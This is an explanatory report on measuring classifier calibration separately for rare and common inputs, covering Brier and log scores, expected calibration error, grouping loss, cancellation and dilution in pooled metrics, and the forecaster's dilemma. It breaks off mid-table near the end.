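# Are a classifier's probabilities as good on rare inputs as on common ones? Measuring calibration group by group

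## What makes a classifier's probabilities good, and what is a rare input?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of categories, such as emails into spam and ordinary mail, or photographs of skin into harmless moles and melanomas. Most classifiers also report a probability for each category, which people use to decide when to act on an answer and when to check it. These probabilities can be poor even when the answers are mostly right. Weather forecasters were comparing stated probabilities with outcomes as early as 1920, and machine learning has adopted their methods. These methods usually produce one figure for a whole test set, and most of a test set tends to resemble the data the classifier learned from. The figure therefore doesn't show whether answers given a 90% probability are still right 90% of the time on the few inputs that look different.

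### Confidence and calibration

The confidence of a classifier is the probability it gives to its own top answer. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, illustrate it with a hundred predictions at confidence 0.8: if the classifier is calibrated, about 80 of them are right. Written out, the requirement is

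P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

A classifier is overconfident if its confidence exceeds its share of right answers, and underconfident if its confidence is lower than that share. Detecting either takes many predictions. If a forecaster gives rain an 80% chance and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been good. Only a long run of 80% forecasts can show whether it rains on about four in five of those days. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Classifier calibration*, distinguish the condition that confidence matches the share of right answers from two stricter ones, which also check the probabilities of the other categories. The weaker condition is enough to detect overconfidence, which concerns only the top answer.

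Calibration matters because it lets people turn probabilities into decisions with a simple rule. If a false alarm does four times as much harm as a miss, the best policy is to act only when the probability exceeds 4/(4+1), or 0.8. Suppose that on some kind of input, predictions made with probability 0.85 come true only 60% of the time. Someone following the rule would still act, causing an average of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 units of harm, where a miss counts as 1 unit. Doing nothing would have caused 0.6.

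To check calibration, one sorts the predictions into bins of similar confidence and compares, bin by bin, the mean confidence with the share of right answers. Silva Filho and colleagues work through a toy example with thirty predictions:

| Confidence | Cases | Mean confidence | Share right | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 7 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| above 0.4, to 0.6 | 10 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
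| above 0.6, to 0.8 | 11 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| above 0.8 | 2 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average of the last column, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |share right − mean confidence|

Here that gives (7 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.26 + 11 × 0.30 + 2 × 0.05) / 30, or about 0.21. Taking absolute values discards the direction of the error. The calibration gap keeps it, because it is the signed difference between mean confidence and accuracy over a group of cases (confidence minus accuracy). For all thirty predictions together, the gap is 0.616 − 0.433, or about 0.18. A positive gap means the classifier is overconfident on that group.

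A reliability diagram plots the same table with one point per bin, showing the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. If calibration is perfect, every point lies on the diagonal. When the stated probability is the confidence, points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence and points above it indicate underconfidence, so the two middle bins of the toy example would sit well below the line. A flat stretch means that the observed frequency stays the same as the stated probability changes, so the different probabilities in that range do not distinguish cases with different outcomes.

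It is easy to read too much into these diagrams. In a table of 123 rain forecasts from 1920, reprinted by Silva Filho and colleagues, it rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts of 40–49%. That is 53% of the time, a mild sign that those forecasts were too low. The 80–89% bin shows rain 100% of the time, but it holds only one forecast. Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram doesn't show how many cases are behind each point, which is why many authors print a histogram with it. The choice of bins also matters. *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2021) plots the same 92 rain forecasts with nine, ten and eleven bins, and the three diagrams look drastically different. Rare inputs are few by definition, so diagrams for them are prone to the same problems.

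### Why calibration is not enough

Suppose 30% of all emails are spam, and a filter reports a 0.3 probability of spam for every email. The filter is perfectly calibrated, because exactly 30% of the emails given a 0.3 are spam. But it is useless as a filter, since it doesn't distinguish spam from other email. Similarly, a classifier that always assigns a probability of one third to each of three equally common iris species has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, even though it ignores its input.

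In *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, Ferrer and Ramos (2024) use such cases to argue that calibration measures should play no part in judging how good a classifier's probabilities are, and are fit only for diagnosing a fault that a developer could then repair. The argument is convincing for choosing between two classifiers, since a slightly miscalibrated filter that catches spam is better than one that gives every message the same probability. But calibration measures are still useful here, because asking whether confidence misleads on a particular kind of input is a form of diagnosis. They need to be paired with a measure on which a constant forecast does not score well.

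That companion is a proper scoring rule: a penalty for a probability forecast whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probability. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would not tempt weather forecasters to state something other than what they believed. His solution, in the form now most common for yes-or-no events, is

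Brier score = average of (p − y)²

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A 70% forecast of rain costs 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry.

Under the squared penalty, a forecaster does best by reporting the true probability. Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.7. Reporting 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, reporting 0.9 gives 0.25, and reporting 1 gives 0.30. If the penalty were instead the absolute difference between p and y, reporting 0.7 would give an expected penalty of 0.42 and reporting 1 would give only 0.30, so the forecaster would do best to exaggerate.

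Brier's original version adds up the squared differences over all categories, so it runs from 0 to 2, and for two categories it is double the modern score. Both versions remain in use, so anyone comparing scores across papers has to check which version each paper uses. On his scale, Brier scored ten actual rain forecasts at 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a constant forecast of 0.3 would have scored 0.42.

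The other common proper rule is the log score:

log score = average of −ln(probability given to the category that turned out to be true)

The log score's penalty is 0.22 when the classifier gives the true category a probability of 0.8, 1.61 when it gives 0.2, 4.61 when it gives 0.01, and infinite when it gives zero. The Brier score in its modern form never exceeds 1. A few confident mistakes can therefore dominate a log score, especially in a small group of cases, while the Brier score limits how much each one can count.

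### The two parts of a Brier score

The Brier score mixes two kinds of failure, and they can be pulled apart. Take all the cases that received the same stated probability p, and let f be the share of them in which the event happened. Their mean Brier score is exactly

(p − f)² + f(1 − f).

The first part is the calibration term. The second is refinement, which remains even when calibration is perfect, because cases with the same probability had different outcomes. For a whole test set, each term is the average of its values over the groups, weighted by group size.

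Suppose a spam filter gives ten emails a 0.9 probability of being spam, and seven of them are. Its Brier score is 0.25, of which 0.04 is calibration loss and 0.21 is refinement loss. Replacing every 0.9 with 0.7 would remove the calibration loss. Relabelling can't reduce the refinement loss, because the filter gave all ten emails the same number. That would take a filter that can tell the spam from the ordinary messages. The split also works for more than two categories. In a ten-case, three-category example from Silva Filho and colleagues, a Brier score of 0.71, on a scale from 0 to 2, divides into 0.19 for calibration and 0.52 for refinement.

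Real classifiers seldom give exactly the same number twice, so in practice one has to group similar probabilities, and then the simple split is only approximate. Dimitriadis and colleagues avoid arbitrary bins by fitting a curve from stated probability to observed frequency, under the single constraint that it never falls. The fit chooses its own groups, and the resulting split is exact. They applied it to rain forecasts for Niamey, in Niger, in the summer of 2016. Their published terms give the following, with a constant forecast at the observed frequency of rain for comparison:

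| Forecast | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| European weather centre's ensemble | 0.066 | 0.200 | 0.266 |
| The same type of forecast, statistically corrected | 0.018 | 0.214 | 0.232 |
| Purely statistical forecast | 0.017 | 0.188 | 0.206 |
| Constant forecast | 0 | 0.244 | 0.244 |

(The third row is off by 0.001 through rounding.)

The corrected ensemble and the purely statistical forecast are almost equally well calibrated, so a calibration measure alone would rate them about the same. But the statistical forecast is clearly better, because it separates wet days from dry ones more sharply. The raw ensemble separates wet days from dry ones better than its corrected version does, but it is so poorly calibrated that it scores worse than a forecast that never changes. Ferrer and Ramos recommend dividing a classifier's score by that of the constant forecast,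 so that a ratio above 1 means the classifier does worse than ignoring the input. The raw ensemble's ratio is about 1.09.

### Four meanings of "rare"

Researchers use "rare", "outlying" and "out-of-distribution" for at least four situations, and a stated 90% raises a different problem in each.

In this report, a rare input is one that is poorly represented in the data the classifier learned from, and a common input is one that is well represented. *Beyond Confidence* (Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues, 2023) borrows an example from cognitive science, the penguin, which is a bird but looks little like a dove or a sparrow. The paper uses it to illustrate inputs that have a correct label but few close relatives in the training data. Such inputs occur even in ordinary data. *Invariant Feature Learning for Generalized Long-Tailed Classification* (Tang, Tao and colleagues, 2022) gives the case of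 a brown dove in a collection where most doves are white, and points out that collecting equal numbers of pictures for every category does not remove this imbalance. There are several competing ways to measure how well an input is represented.

An input can also come from a shifted source. For example, a hospital may buy a tumour detector that was trained on tissue slides from a few other hospitals, a case included in the *WILDS* benchmark (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020). The mix of inputs changes, but the categories and the meaning of "tumour" stay the same. This is usually called covariate shift, which *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines as a change in the distribution of inputs while the relation between input and label stays fixed. The shift is a property of the batch, so a single slide from the new hospital may look just like the old ones. This case can also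 be hard to separate from that of the penguin, since, as Koh and colleagues note, a source may be present in the training data but at a very low frequency.

Some inputs belong to none of the classifier's classes. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe a food classifier that receives a selfie. Every class it can choose is wrong, so its accuracy on selfies is zero and any confidence is overconfidence. For such inputs, researchers therefore ask instead whether the system can detect and reject them. Mixing them into a group of rare but labelled inputs would make the classifier look more overconfident on that group than it is. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats new categories and changed appearance as independent of each other. A classifier with no category for bicycles can therefore be given an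 ordinary street photograph of one.

Finally, the class may be rare. In Tang and colleagues' example of a photo collection with thousands of dogs and a handful of pandas, "panda" is a rare class, even if each panda picture is clear and much like the others. Yuksekgonul and colleagues define the two kinds of rarity separately. The rarity of an input x is −max log P(x | y), with the maximum taken over the classes y, and it is high when x would be unusual in every class. The rarity of a class is −log P(y), which does not depend on the input. A brown dove is a rare input from what may be a common class, while a typical panda picture is an ordinary input from a rare class. Class rarity is a property of the outcome, which is unknown when the classifier gives its probability, and this affects how one may divide the test cases.

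Studies use the same terms differently, so a term alone doesn't reliably show which of these a study examined. Yang and colleagues use "label shift" when new classes appear, while *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* uses it for changes such as reweighted or mislabelled classes. In the survey by Yang and colleagues, "outlier" means a case that stands out within a given dataset, with no training data involved.

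With rare and common inputs defined, the question about the 90% becomes precise. Calibration, as Ferrer and Ramos stress, always holds relative to some distribution of cases, and a classifier may be calibrated for one distribution and miscalibrated for another. Common inputs form one such distribution and rare inputs another, and the requirement splits in two:

P(answer is right | confidence = p, input is common) = p

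P(answer is right | confidence = p, input is rare) = p

To test calibration at 0.9, we can collect the common inputs on which the classifier gave its answer a probability of about 0.9, count how many answers were right, and do the same for the rare inputs. If nine in ten answers were right on the common inputs and seven in ten on the rare ones, the stated probability is accurate for common inputs but 0.2 too high for rare ones.

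## How can a good overall score hide bad probabilities on rare inputs?

A pooled score, computed over all test cases, can look good while the probabilities for rare inputs are badly wrong. One reason is that rare inputs make up a small share of the test set, so even large errors on them barely change an average. The other is that errors can cancel. If a classifier is overconfident on rare inputs and underconfident on common ones, the errors offset each other in any measure that compares confidence with average accuracy across all cases of equal confidence. To detect either problem, one can split the test cases into non-overlapping groups (strata), such as common and rare inputs, and score each group separately.

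### Ten thousand answers at 90% confidence

Suppose a classifier answers 10,000 cases, always with confidence 0.90. It gets 91% of the 9,800 common inputs right, but only 41% of the 200 rare ones. The Brier scores below compare the confidence with whether the top answer was right (1) or wrong (0).

| | Cases | Right answers | Accuracy | Calibration gap | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
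| Common inputs | 9,800 | 8,918 | 0.91 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.082 |
| Rare inputs | 200 | 82 | 0.41 | +0.49 | 0.49 | 0.482 |
| Pooled | 10,000 | 9,000 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.090 |

The pooled ECE is exactly zero because the classifier's confidence is 0.90 and it is right 90% of the time overall. But on rare inputs it is wrong more often than right. It got 82 of the 200 rare inputs right, 98 fewer than the 180 that its confidence implied. On common inputs it got 98 more right than the 8,820 implied, which exactly offsets the shortfall.

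An error of one percentage point on the common inputs can hide an opposite error of 49 points on the rare ones, because there are 49 times as many common inputs. The smaller the rare stratum, the smaller the error on common inputs needed to offset its error. Such a balance need not be a coincidence, because developers often adjust a classifier's probabilities until confidence matches accuracy on a pooled set of cases. If the classifier is still overconfident on rare inputs after that, it must be slightly underconfident on common ones for the pooled figures to match.

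### Dilution

The Brier score is an average of one penalty per case, so the pooled score is the average of the stratum scores, weighted by size:

pooled Brier score = Σ (cases in stratum / all cases) × (Brier score of stratum)

In the example, this gives 0.98 × 0.082 + 0.02 × 0.482 = 0.090. Every penalty is a square and therefore at least zero, so an overconfident answer in one stratum can't cancel out an underconfident answer in another. But the rare inputs carry a weight of only 0.02. If the classifier had done as well on them as on the common inputs, the pooled score would have been 0.082. If it had got every one of them wrong, the score would have been 0.097. The difference is about 0.015, and a modest change on the common inputs could shift the score by the same amount. The log score is also an average over cases and dilutes errors in the same way. In the example, it is 0.30 for common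 inputs, 1.40 for rare ones and 0.33 overall.

Pooled measures of calibration can also hide large errors in particular groups. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) examines a program that predicts, partway through an AI agent's task, whether the agent will succeed or fail. The pooled calibration gaps were 0.017 for predictions of success and 0.042 for predictions of failure, but three groups of predictions had gaps of 0.142, 0.111 and 0.105. The pooled figures were lower because they averaged in many groups with smaller gaps. An adjustment for how often failures occur had already reduced the pooled gap for failure from 0.106 to 0.042, but it left the largest group errors essentially unchanged.

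Researchers who build programs to find outliers, such as implausible health records in a cancer registry, know this problem. In *Evaluating outlier probabilities*, Röchner, Marques and colleagues (2024) recommend stratified and weighted versions of the usual measures because outliers are typically a very small percentage of the records. However, they stratify by whether each record really is an outlier, which is what the program has to predict, so their strata are a different kind of group from common and rare inputs.

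A pooled score can also make a model look worse than it is on the inputs it was built for. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, studied predictions of death after a heart valve procedure. They divided Dutch patients by how closely they resembled the patients in the model's development data. In some settings, acceptable overall performance hid clinically relevant deficits in some subgroups. In others, overall performance was poor, but the model did about as well in some subgroups as in its original validation.

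### Cancellation

ECE is subject to both problems, because it adds up the errors within each confidence bin before it takes the absolute value. For bin b and stratum k, let d(b,k) be the number of right answers minus the sum of the stated confidences. In the example there is only one bin, and d is +98 for the common inputs and −98 for the rare ones. With N cases in all,

pooled ECE = (1/N) Σ_b |Σ_k d(b,k)|

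weighted mean of the stratum ECEs = (1/N) Σ_b Σ_k |d(b,k)|

The triangle inequality says that the absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values. A weighted mean is also never larger than its largest member. Therefore

pooled ECE ≤ weighted mean of the stratum ECEs ≤ largest stratum ECE.

In the example, the overall calibration error is 0, the weighted mean of the strata's errors is 0.0196, and the error on rare inputs is 0.49. Errors in opposite directions cancel in the overall figure but not in the weighted mean. The weighted mean still gives rare inputs little weight, so only the third figure shows how bad their probabilities are. The first two figures are equal if, within every bin, all strata err in the same direction.

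The proof requires the same bins for every stratum and for the pooled data. If an analyst uses fewer, wider bins for a small stratum, overconfidence at one confidence level can cancel underconfidence at another within the same bin. The pooled ECE can then exceed the weighted mean of the stratum ECEs.

A plain average, in which every stratum counts equally, is not always safer than the pooled ECE. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), a tutorial on the confidence scores of a model named Laya, includes such an average among its measures. In the 10,000-case example it would be 0.25, which is alarming. But Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that an unweighted mean comes with no guarantee. If the classifier were instead overconfident by 0.10 on the common inputs and perfectly calibrated on the rare ones, the pooled ECE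 would be 0.098, while the unweighted mean would be only 0.05.

The Laya tutorial gives a real example of both mechanisms. The pooled ECE over 1,065 items was 0.073, which the tutorial describes as acceptable-looking on its own. But one group of 681 items was underconfident by 0.05, and another group was overconfident by 0.22. The errors were in opposite directions, and the larger group dominated the average.

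Lin and colleagues found a clearer case of cancellation when they had a language model answer 300 questions by looking up articles step by step. At each step, the model stated the probability that its final answer would be right. The pooled calibration error over 954 steps was 0.125, but the calibration gap rose from −0.166 (underconfident) at the first step to +0.320 (overconfident) at the sixth. Adjusting the probabilities with a single curve fitted to all steps cut the pooled error to 0.028 but hardly changed the overconfidence at the late steps. The groups here are steps in a task rather than rare and common inputs, but errors can cancel in the same way. The researchers' figure for the largest calibration error at any single step left out steps with fewer than 30 cases, which removed the two steps with the largest gaps. A similar minimum can exclude rare inputs from a report.

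In both of these cases, the researchers knew which groups to compare. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, look for groups that nobody has defined in advance. They first built an artificial dataset with three clusters, in which the true log-odds of the outcome were one unit below the classifier's estimate, equal to it, or one unit above. Where the classifier's estimate was 0.50, the true probabilities were 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73. The pooled reliability diagram looked almost perfect because the errors cancelled, but the diagrams for separate clusters showed large errors. Their method learns which inputs tend to have similar errors and averages the errors among neighbours. Although the method had no information about the clusters, its error estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true errors. They then applied it to twelve language models on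 four benchmarks and found regions of over- and underconfidence in many settings. Some combinations of model and benchmark, however, had mostly the same bias throughout, so little of the error would cancel in an overall score.

### How much error does cancellation hide?

With squared errors, one can calculate the hidden part exactly. Take all cases with confidence s. Let w_k be the share of them in stratum k, q_k the true frequency of right answers in that stratum, and c the frequency over all strata together, so that c = Σ w_k q_k. Then

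Σ w_k (s − q_k)² = (s − c)² + Σ w_k (q_k − c)².

To see why, write s − q_k as (s − c) + (c − q_k) and expand the square. The cross term is 2(s − c) Σ w_k (c − q_k), which is zero because c is the weighted mean of the q_k. Averaging over all confidence levels gives the general result:

calibration error given confidence and stratum = calibration error given confidence alone + variance of the strata's true frequencies at equal confidence.

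In the example, the left side is 0.98 × 0.01² + 0.02 × 0.49² = 0.0049. The calibration error given confidence alone is zero, so all of the 0.0049 is variance between the strata.

Pooling also hides the calibration error when we divide a Brier score, because it counts that error as refinement. The pooled score of 0.0900 divides into 0 for calibration and 0.0900 for refinement. Dividing it within each stratum and taking the weighted average gives 0.0049 for calibration and 0.0851 for refinement. Replacing 0.90 with 0.91 for common inputs and with 0.41 for rare ones would remove the 0.0049, but an analyst who saw only the pooled division would conclude that relabelling the probabilities could not help.

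The variance is still an average over cases, so a large error on a few inputs also has little effect on it. Two equally large strata with true frequencies of 0.83 and 0.97 at confidence 0.90 would also give 0.0049. The same variance could therefore come from a moderate error on every input or a severe error on a few.

### Grouping loss

The same variance appears in a more general theory that doesn't depend on a particular choice of strata. *Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a calibrated classifier that assigns a group of people a 0.6 probability of cancer. Sixty percent of the group has cancer, but half could belong to a subgroup in which everyone has it and half to one in which only 20% do. The stated probability would then be wrong for every individual, and a reliability diagram would not reveal the error.

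They use an earlier result by Meelis Kull and Peter Flach, which divides the expected Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

Grouping loss is the variance of the true probabilities among cases with the same confidence. If the two cancer subgroups are equally large, their grouping loss is 0.4² = 0.16. Irreducible loss is what remains even if the classifier reports the true probability for every input, because the input doesn't fully determine the outcome. Grouping loss and irreducible loss together make up refinement.

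The true probability for an individual case is unknown, because a person either has cancer or doesn't, and there is usually no second identical case. But we can divide the inputs into regions and measure how often the outcome occurs in each. The variance between regions can't exceed the total variance, so it gives a lower bound on grouping loss. If predictions made with a confidence of 0.7 are right 60% of the time in one region and 80% in another equally large one, grouping loss at that confidence is at least 0.01. Common and rare inputs can serve as the regions, so the identity above is a special case. In the 10,000-case example, grouping loss is at least 0.0049, and it would be higher if the true probabilities also varied within the two strata.

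Perez-Lebel and colleagues don't choose the regions by hand. For image classifiers, their procedure is as follows:

1. Split the test cases in half and sort them into 15 equally wide confidence bins.
2. In each bin, use the first half to fit a decision tree that separates right answers from wrong ones. The tree works on the network's internal representation of the inputs, and may create at most one region per 30 cases.
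3. On the second half, calculate the share of right answers in each region and the variance between regions.
4. Subtract the variance expected from chance and the variance that binning creates.

The first step guards against overfitting, because a tree can always find regions that differ by luck in the cases it was fitted to. Those differences should disappear in the second half. The last step corrects for two effects that raise the estimate. First, small regions have different observed frequencies even when their true frequencies are equal. Second, a bin combines cases with different confidences, and a case with confidence 0.99 should turn out right more often than one with 0.94. For a calibrated classifier, this binning effect is at most 1/(4 × 15²), or about 0.001, but it can be larger for a miscalibrated one.

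They applied this procedure to image classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. One test set, ImageNet-R, contains paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of 200 of those categories. They also tested BART, a language model, on questions from Yahoo Answers. BART judged whether a proposed topic was correct for a question, with topics drawn either from five it had been trained on or from five new ones. The last column gives the bound after isotonic recalibration, which fits a curve that never decreases to the observed frequencies and replaces each confidence with the curve's value.

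| Classifier and test data | Calibration loss | Lower bound on grouping loss | Lower bound after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt Large, renditions | 0.029 | 0.055 | 0.060 |
| ConvNeXt Tiny, renditions | 0.017 | 0.036 | 0.039 |
| ViT L-16, renditions | 0.096 | 0.044 | 0.043 |
| ViT B-16, renditions | 0.044 | 0.019 | 0.021 |
| AlexNet, renditions | 0.063 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| ConvNeXt Tiny, ordinary photographs | 0.028 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
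| BART, familiar topics | 0.026 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| BART, new topics | 0.091 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

On ImageNet-R, the variation hidden by averaging was larger than the calibration loss for both ConvNeXt models. The bound of 0.036 corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.19 between a region's true frequency and the average for cases with the same confidence. Recalibration reduced the calibration loss of every image classifier in the table to 0.000 but had almost no effect on the bound. This is expected, because recalibration gives the same new confidence to all cases that had the same old one, so it can't separate them. After recalibration, ConvNeXt Tiny was still strongly overconfident on one part of the inputs and underconfident on the other.

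The results show that cancellation can be substantial when inputs differ from the training data, but not that classifiers are overconfident on rare inputs in particular. The tree separates regions that differ in accuracy, whether or not they are rare in the training data. When Perez-Lebel and colleagues looked at the images, the regions seemed to reflect how realistic an image was or what kind of rendition it was. For ConvNeXt Large, they found a larger bound when every image had artificial snow (0.030) than when they mixed 19 kinds of corruption (0.016). They suggested that differences created by one kind of corruption may cancel those created by another.

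The near-zero result for ordinary photographs, where no bound exceeded about 0.003, also does not rule out a problem with rare inputs. Suppose rare inputs make up 2% of the cases and their accuracy is 0.30 lower than that of common inputs with the same confidence. The variance this creates is 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.30², or about 0.0018, which is within the reported range even though the error would matter a great deal to anyone relying on those answers. The tree might also fail to isolate the rare inputs, and the bound would then miss part of even this small variance.

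*Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) estimates the lower bound on grouping loss for language models by comparing error rates between subgroups with equal confidence. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) examines when grouping loss must lead to bad decisions. The earlier rule accepts an answer only when confidence is above 0.8, because accepting a wrong answer has a penalty of 4 and rejecting a right one has a penalty of 1. If the average true probability at some confidence is 0.9, the individual probabilities can all be at least 0.8 as long as their variance is at most (1 − 0.9) × (0.9 − 0.8) = 0.01. Only a larger variance proves that some decisions are wrong.

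The 0.0049 in the 10,000-case example is below that limit, so we can't conclude anything from the variance alone. But the stratum scores show that accepting the answers on rare inputs is a mistake, because the average loss is 0.59 × 4 = 2.36 units per case, compared with 0.41 for rejecting them.

### A calibration error that takes rarity into account

If the question is specifically about rare inputs, one can use rarity itself to form the strata and average absolute errors, as ECE does. Xiong, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks*, a study of 504 image classifiers, define a measure of this kind. They call it the proximity-informed expected calibration error, or PIECE. An input's proximity is high if similar inputs are close by and low if it is isolated. The definition is

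PIECE = average of |P(answer is right | confidence, proximity) − confidence|,

where ECE would use P(answer is right | confidence) instead.

Their example has two equally large groups, one with low proximity and one with high proximity. The classifier gives every answer a confidence of 0.7, but the true probability of a right answer is 0.5 in the low-proximity group and 0.9 in the high-proximity group. These average to 0.7, so ECE is 0. PIECE is 0.5 × |0.5 − 0.7| + 0.5 × |0.9 − 0.7| = 0.2. They prove that PIECE is always at least as large as ECE, with equality only if no errors cancel between levels of proximity. This is the earlier inequality between pooled ECE and the weighted mean of the stratum ECEs, with proximity as the stratifying variable.

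Like that weighted mean, PIECE prevents errors in different groups from cancelling out, but it still dilutes the errors of a small group. The value of 0.2 stands out because each group contains half of the cases. The same formula gives only 0.0196 for the common and rare inputs in the 10,000-case example, even though the classifier is overconfident by 0.49 on the rare ones. PIECE can therefore show that a pooled ECE is too favourable, but rare inputs still need a separate score.

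The difference between ECE and PIECE can grow when a classifier appears to improve. Xiong and colleagues measured both for a language model that sorted Yahoo Answers questions by topic. Its ECE was 0.046 and its PIECE was 0.047, so there was little cancellation. They then applied temperature scaling, which rescales all of a classifier's raw scores by one constant. ECE fell to 0.005, but PIECE fell only to 0.022. The scaling had removed most of the error shared by all inputs, and much of what was left cancelled in the pooled figure. For an image classifier tested on photographs of plants and animals, the difference after temperature scaling was much smaller, with an ECE of 0.020 and a PIECE of 0.023. Part of any such difference may be due to chance, because PIECE divides the cases more finely and leaves fewer in each cell.

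## Should cases be split by input, by forecast or by outcome?

Scoring common and rare cases separately requires a rule for sorting them. The rule can use the input (photographs unlike those in the training data), the forecast (cases with a stated probability above 0.9) or the outcome (patients who turned out to have the disease). A proper scoring rule stays proper on any group chosen by input. Groups chosen by forecast can be used to check one classifier's calibration, but competing forecasters can exploit them. In a group chosen by outcome, forecasters can improve their scores by exaggerating the probability of that outcome. Several measures designed for rare classes group cases this way.

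### Splitting by input

Let η be the true probability of an event for a given input, and p the stated probability. The expected Brier penalty for that input is

η(1 − p)² + (1 − η)p² = (p − η)² + η(1 − η).

Prati and Johari (2026) use this identity in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* to prove that the Brier score is proper. The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, so p = η minimises the expected penalty. For any set A of inputs, the expected score on A is the average of the expected penalties for the inputs in A. Stating the true probability minimises each of these penalties, so it also minimises their average. The same argument works for the log score and every other proper rule, because it relies only on the true probability minimising the expected penalty for each input.

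The argument fails if the outcome decides which cases belong to A. If A contains only cases in which the event happened, the penalty is (1 − p)², and p = 1 minimises it whatever the true probability was. Take 1,000 cases with a true probability of 0.3. Over all of them, a forecast of 0.3 has an expected score of 0.21, and a forecast of 1 has an expected score of 0.70. Over the 300 or so cases in which the event happened, a forecast of 0.3 scores 0.49 and a forecast of 1 scores 0, the best possible.

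The proof also assumes that the classifier received the information that decides the split. Suppose two hospitals send equal numbers of a certain kind of scan, and 20% of these scans come from patients with a tumour at one hospital and 40% at the other. A classifier given only the scan should output 0.3. Splitting by hospital would then show that this probability is too high at the first hospital and too low at the second. Both are real errors that someone who knew the hospital could correct, but the classifier couldn't have avoided them.

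An analyst can test a split by asking whether each case could have been assigned to its group before anyone knew the outcome. Some common splits fail this test, such as sorting images by their true class, which is a split by outcome. Sorting them by the class that the classifier chose is a split by forecast. Sorting answers into right and wrong ones is also a split by outcome. If a calibrated classifier gives every answer a confidence of 0.9, its calibration gap is +0.9 on the wrong answers and −0.1 on the right ones, even though its probabilities need no correction. A split by distance from the training data can also depend on the outcome, if the analyst measures each case's distance to the training examples of its true class.

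### The forecaster's dilemma

People often judge forecasters only after a disaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) cites the economists who became famous for predicting the 2008 financial crisis and the Italian scientists tried for not warning of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake. If only disasters count, always predicting one becomes a worthwhile strategy, and honest forecasters must choose between accuracy and their reputation.

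Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 observations to show how large the effect can be. Each observation was the sum of a predictable part, with variance 1/3, and an unpredictable part, with variance 2/3. They compared three forecasts. The perfect forecast was the predictable part, the second was always 0, the long-run average, and the third, which they call the extremist, was the perfect forecast plus 2.5. They calculated the mean squared error of each forecast over all observations and then over only those above 1.64, the top 5%.

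| Forecast | All observations | Top 5% of observations |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always 0 | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

Over all observations, the extremist's error is about ten times that of the perfect forecast. Over the top 5%, the extremist comes first.

This happens because an extreme observation is usually partly luck. In this simulation, the predictable part accounts for a third of an observation on average. When the observation is 2, the perfect forecast averages 0.67, which is 1.33 too low, while the extremist's forecast averages 3.17, which is only 1.17 too high. Choosing the highest observations selects cases in which the unpredictable part happened to be large, and adding a constant to every forecast compensates for that.

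A split by outcome does less harm when outcomes are easy to predict. With the total variance fixed at 1, the observations above 1.64 average about 2.06, and the extremist has a lower squared error on them only if the unpredictable variance exceeds 1.25/2.06, or about 0.61.

The dilemma also affects forecasts that give a full probability distribution. Over all cases, Lerch and colleagues found a log score (lower is better) of 1.22 for the perfect forecast and 5.90 for the extremist. Over the top 5%, the scores were 2.30 and 1.88, so the extremist again scored better.

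### Splitting by forecast

Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, explains the difference between splitting by forecast and splitting by outcome with a supermarket that forecasts the daily sales of about 10,000 items. Even a calibrated forecaster fails if we take the items that sold ten units and check whether their average forecast was ten. The items that sold nothing show this most clearly. An item that might sell has positive expected sales, so the forecasts for these items were all above zero and all look too high.

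Suppose half of the items sell one unit a day on average and the other half three, with sales varying at random around those rates (a Poisson distribution). If the forecaster knows the rates, the average forecast for the items that sold nothing is 1.24, which looks like bias. The apparent bias disappears when items are grouped by forecast, because average sales in each group equal the forecast. A reliability diagram also groups cases by forecast.

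This works because the forecasts are already fixed when the analyst forms the groups. If forecasters know the rule in advance, they can change which cases count. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, imagines a weather agency that compares two rainfall systems, A and B, on heavy rain only. B sees A's forecast before issuing its own, and the agency scores both by squared error. He considers four rules for choosing the hours to assess:

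| Hours that count | How a forecaster can exploit the rule |
|---|---|
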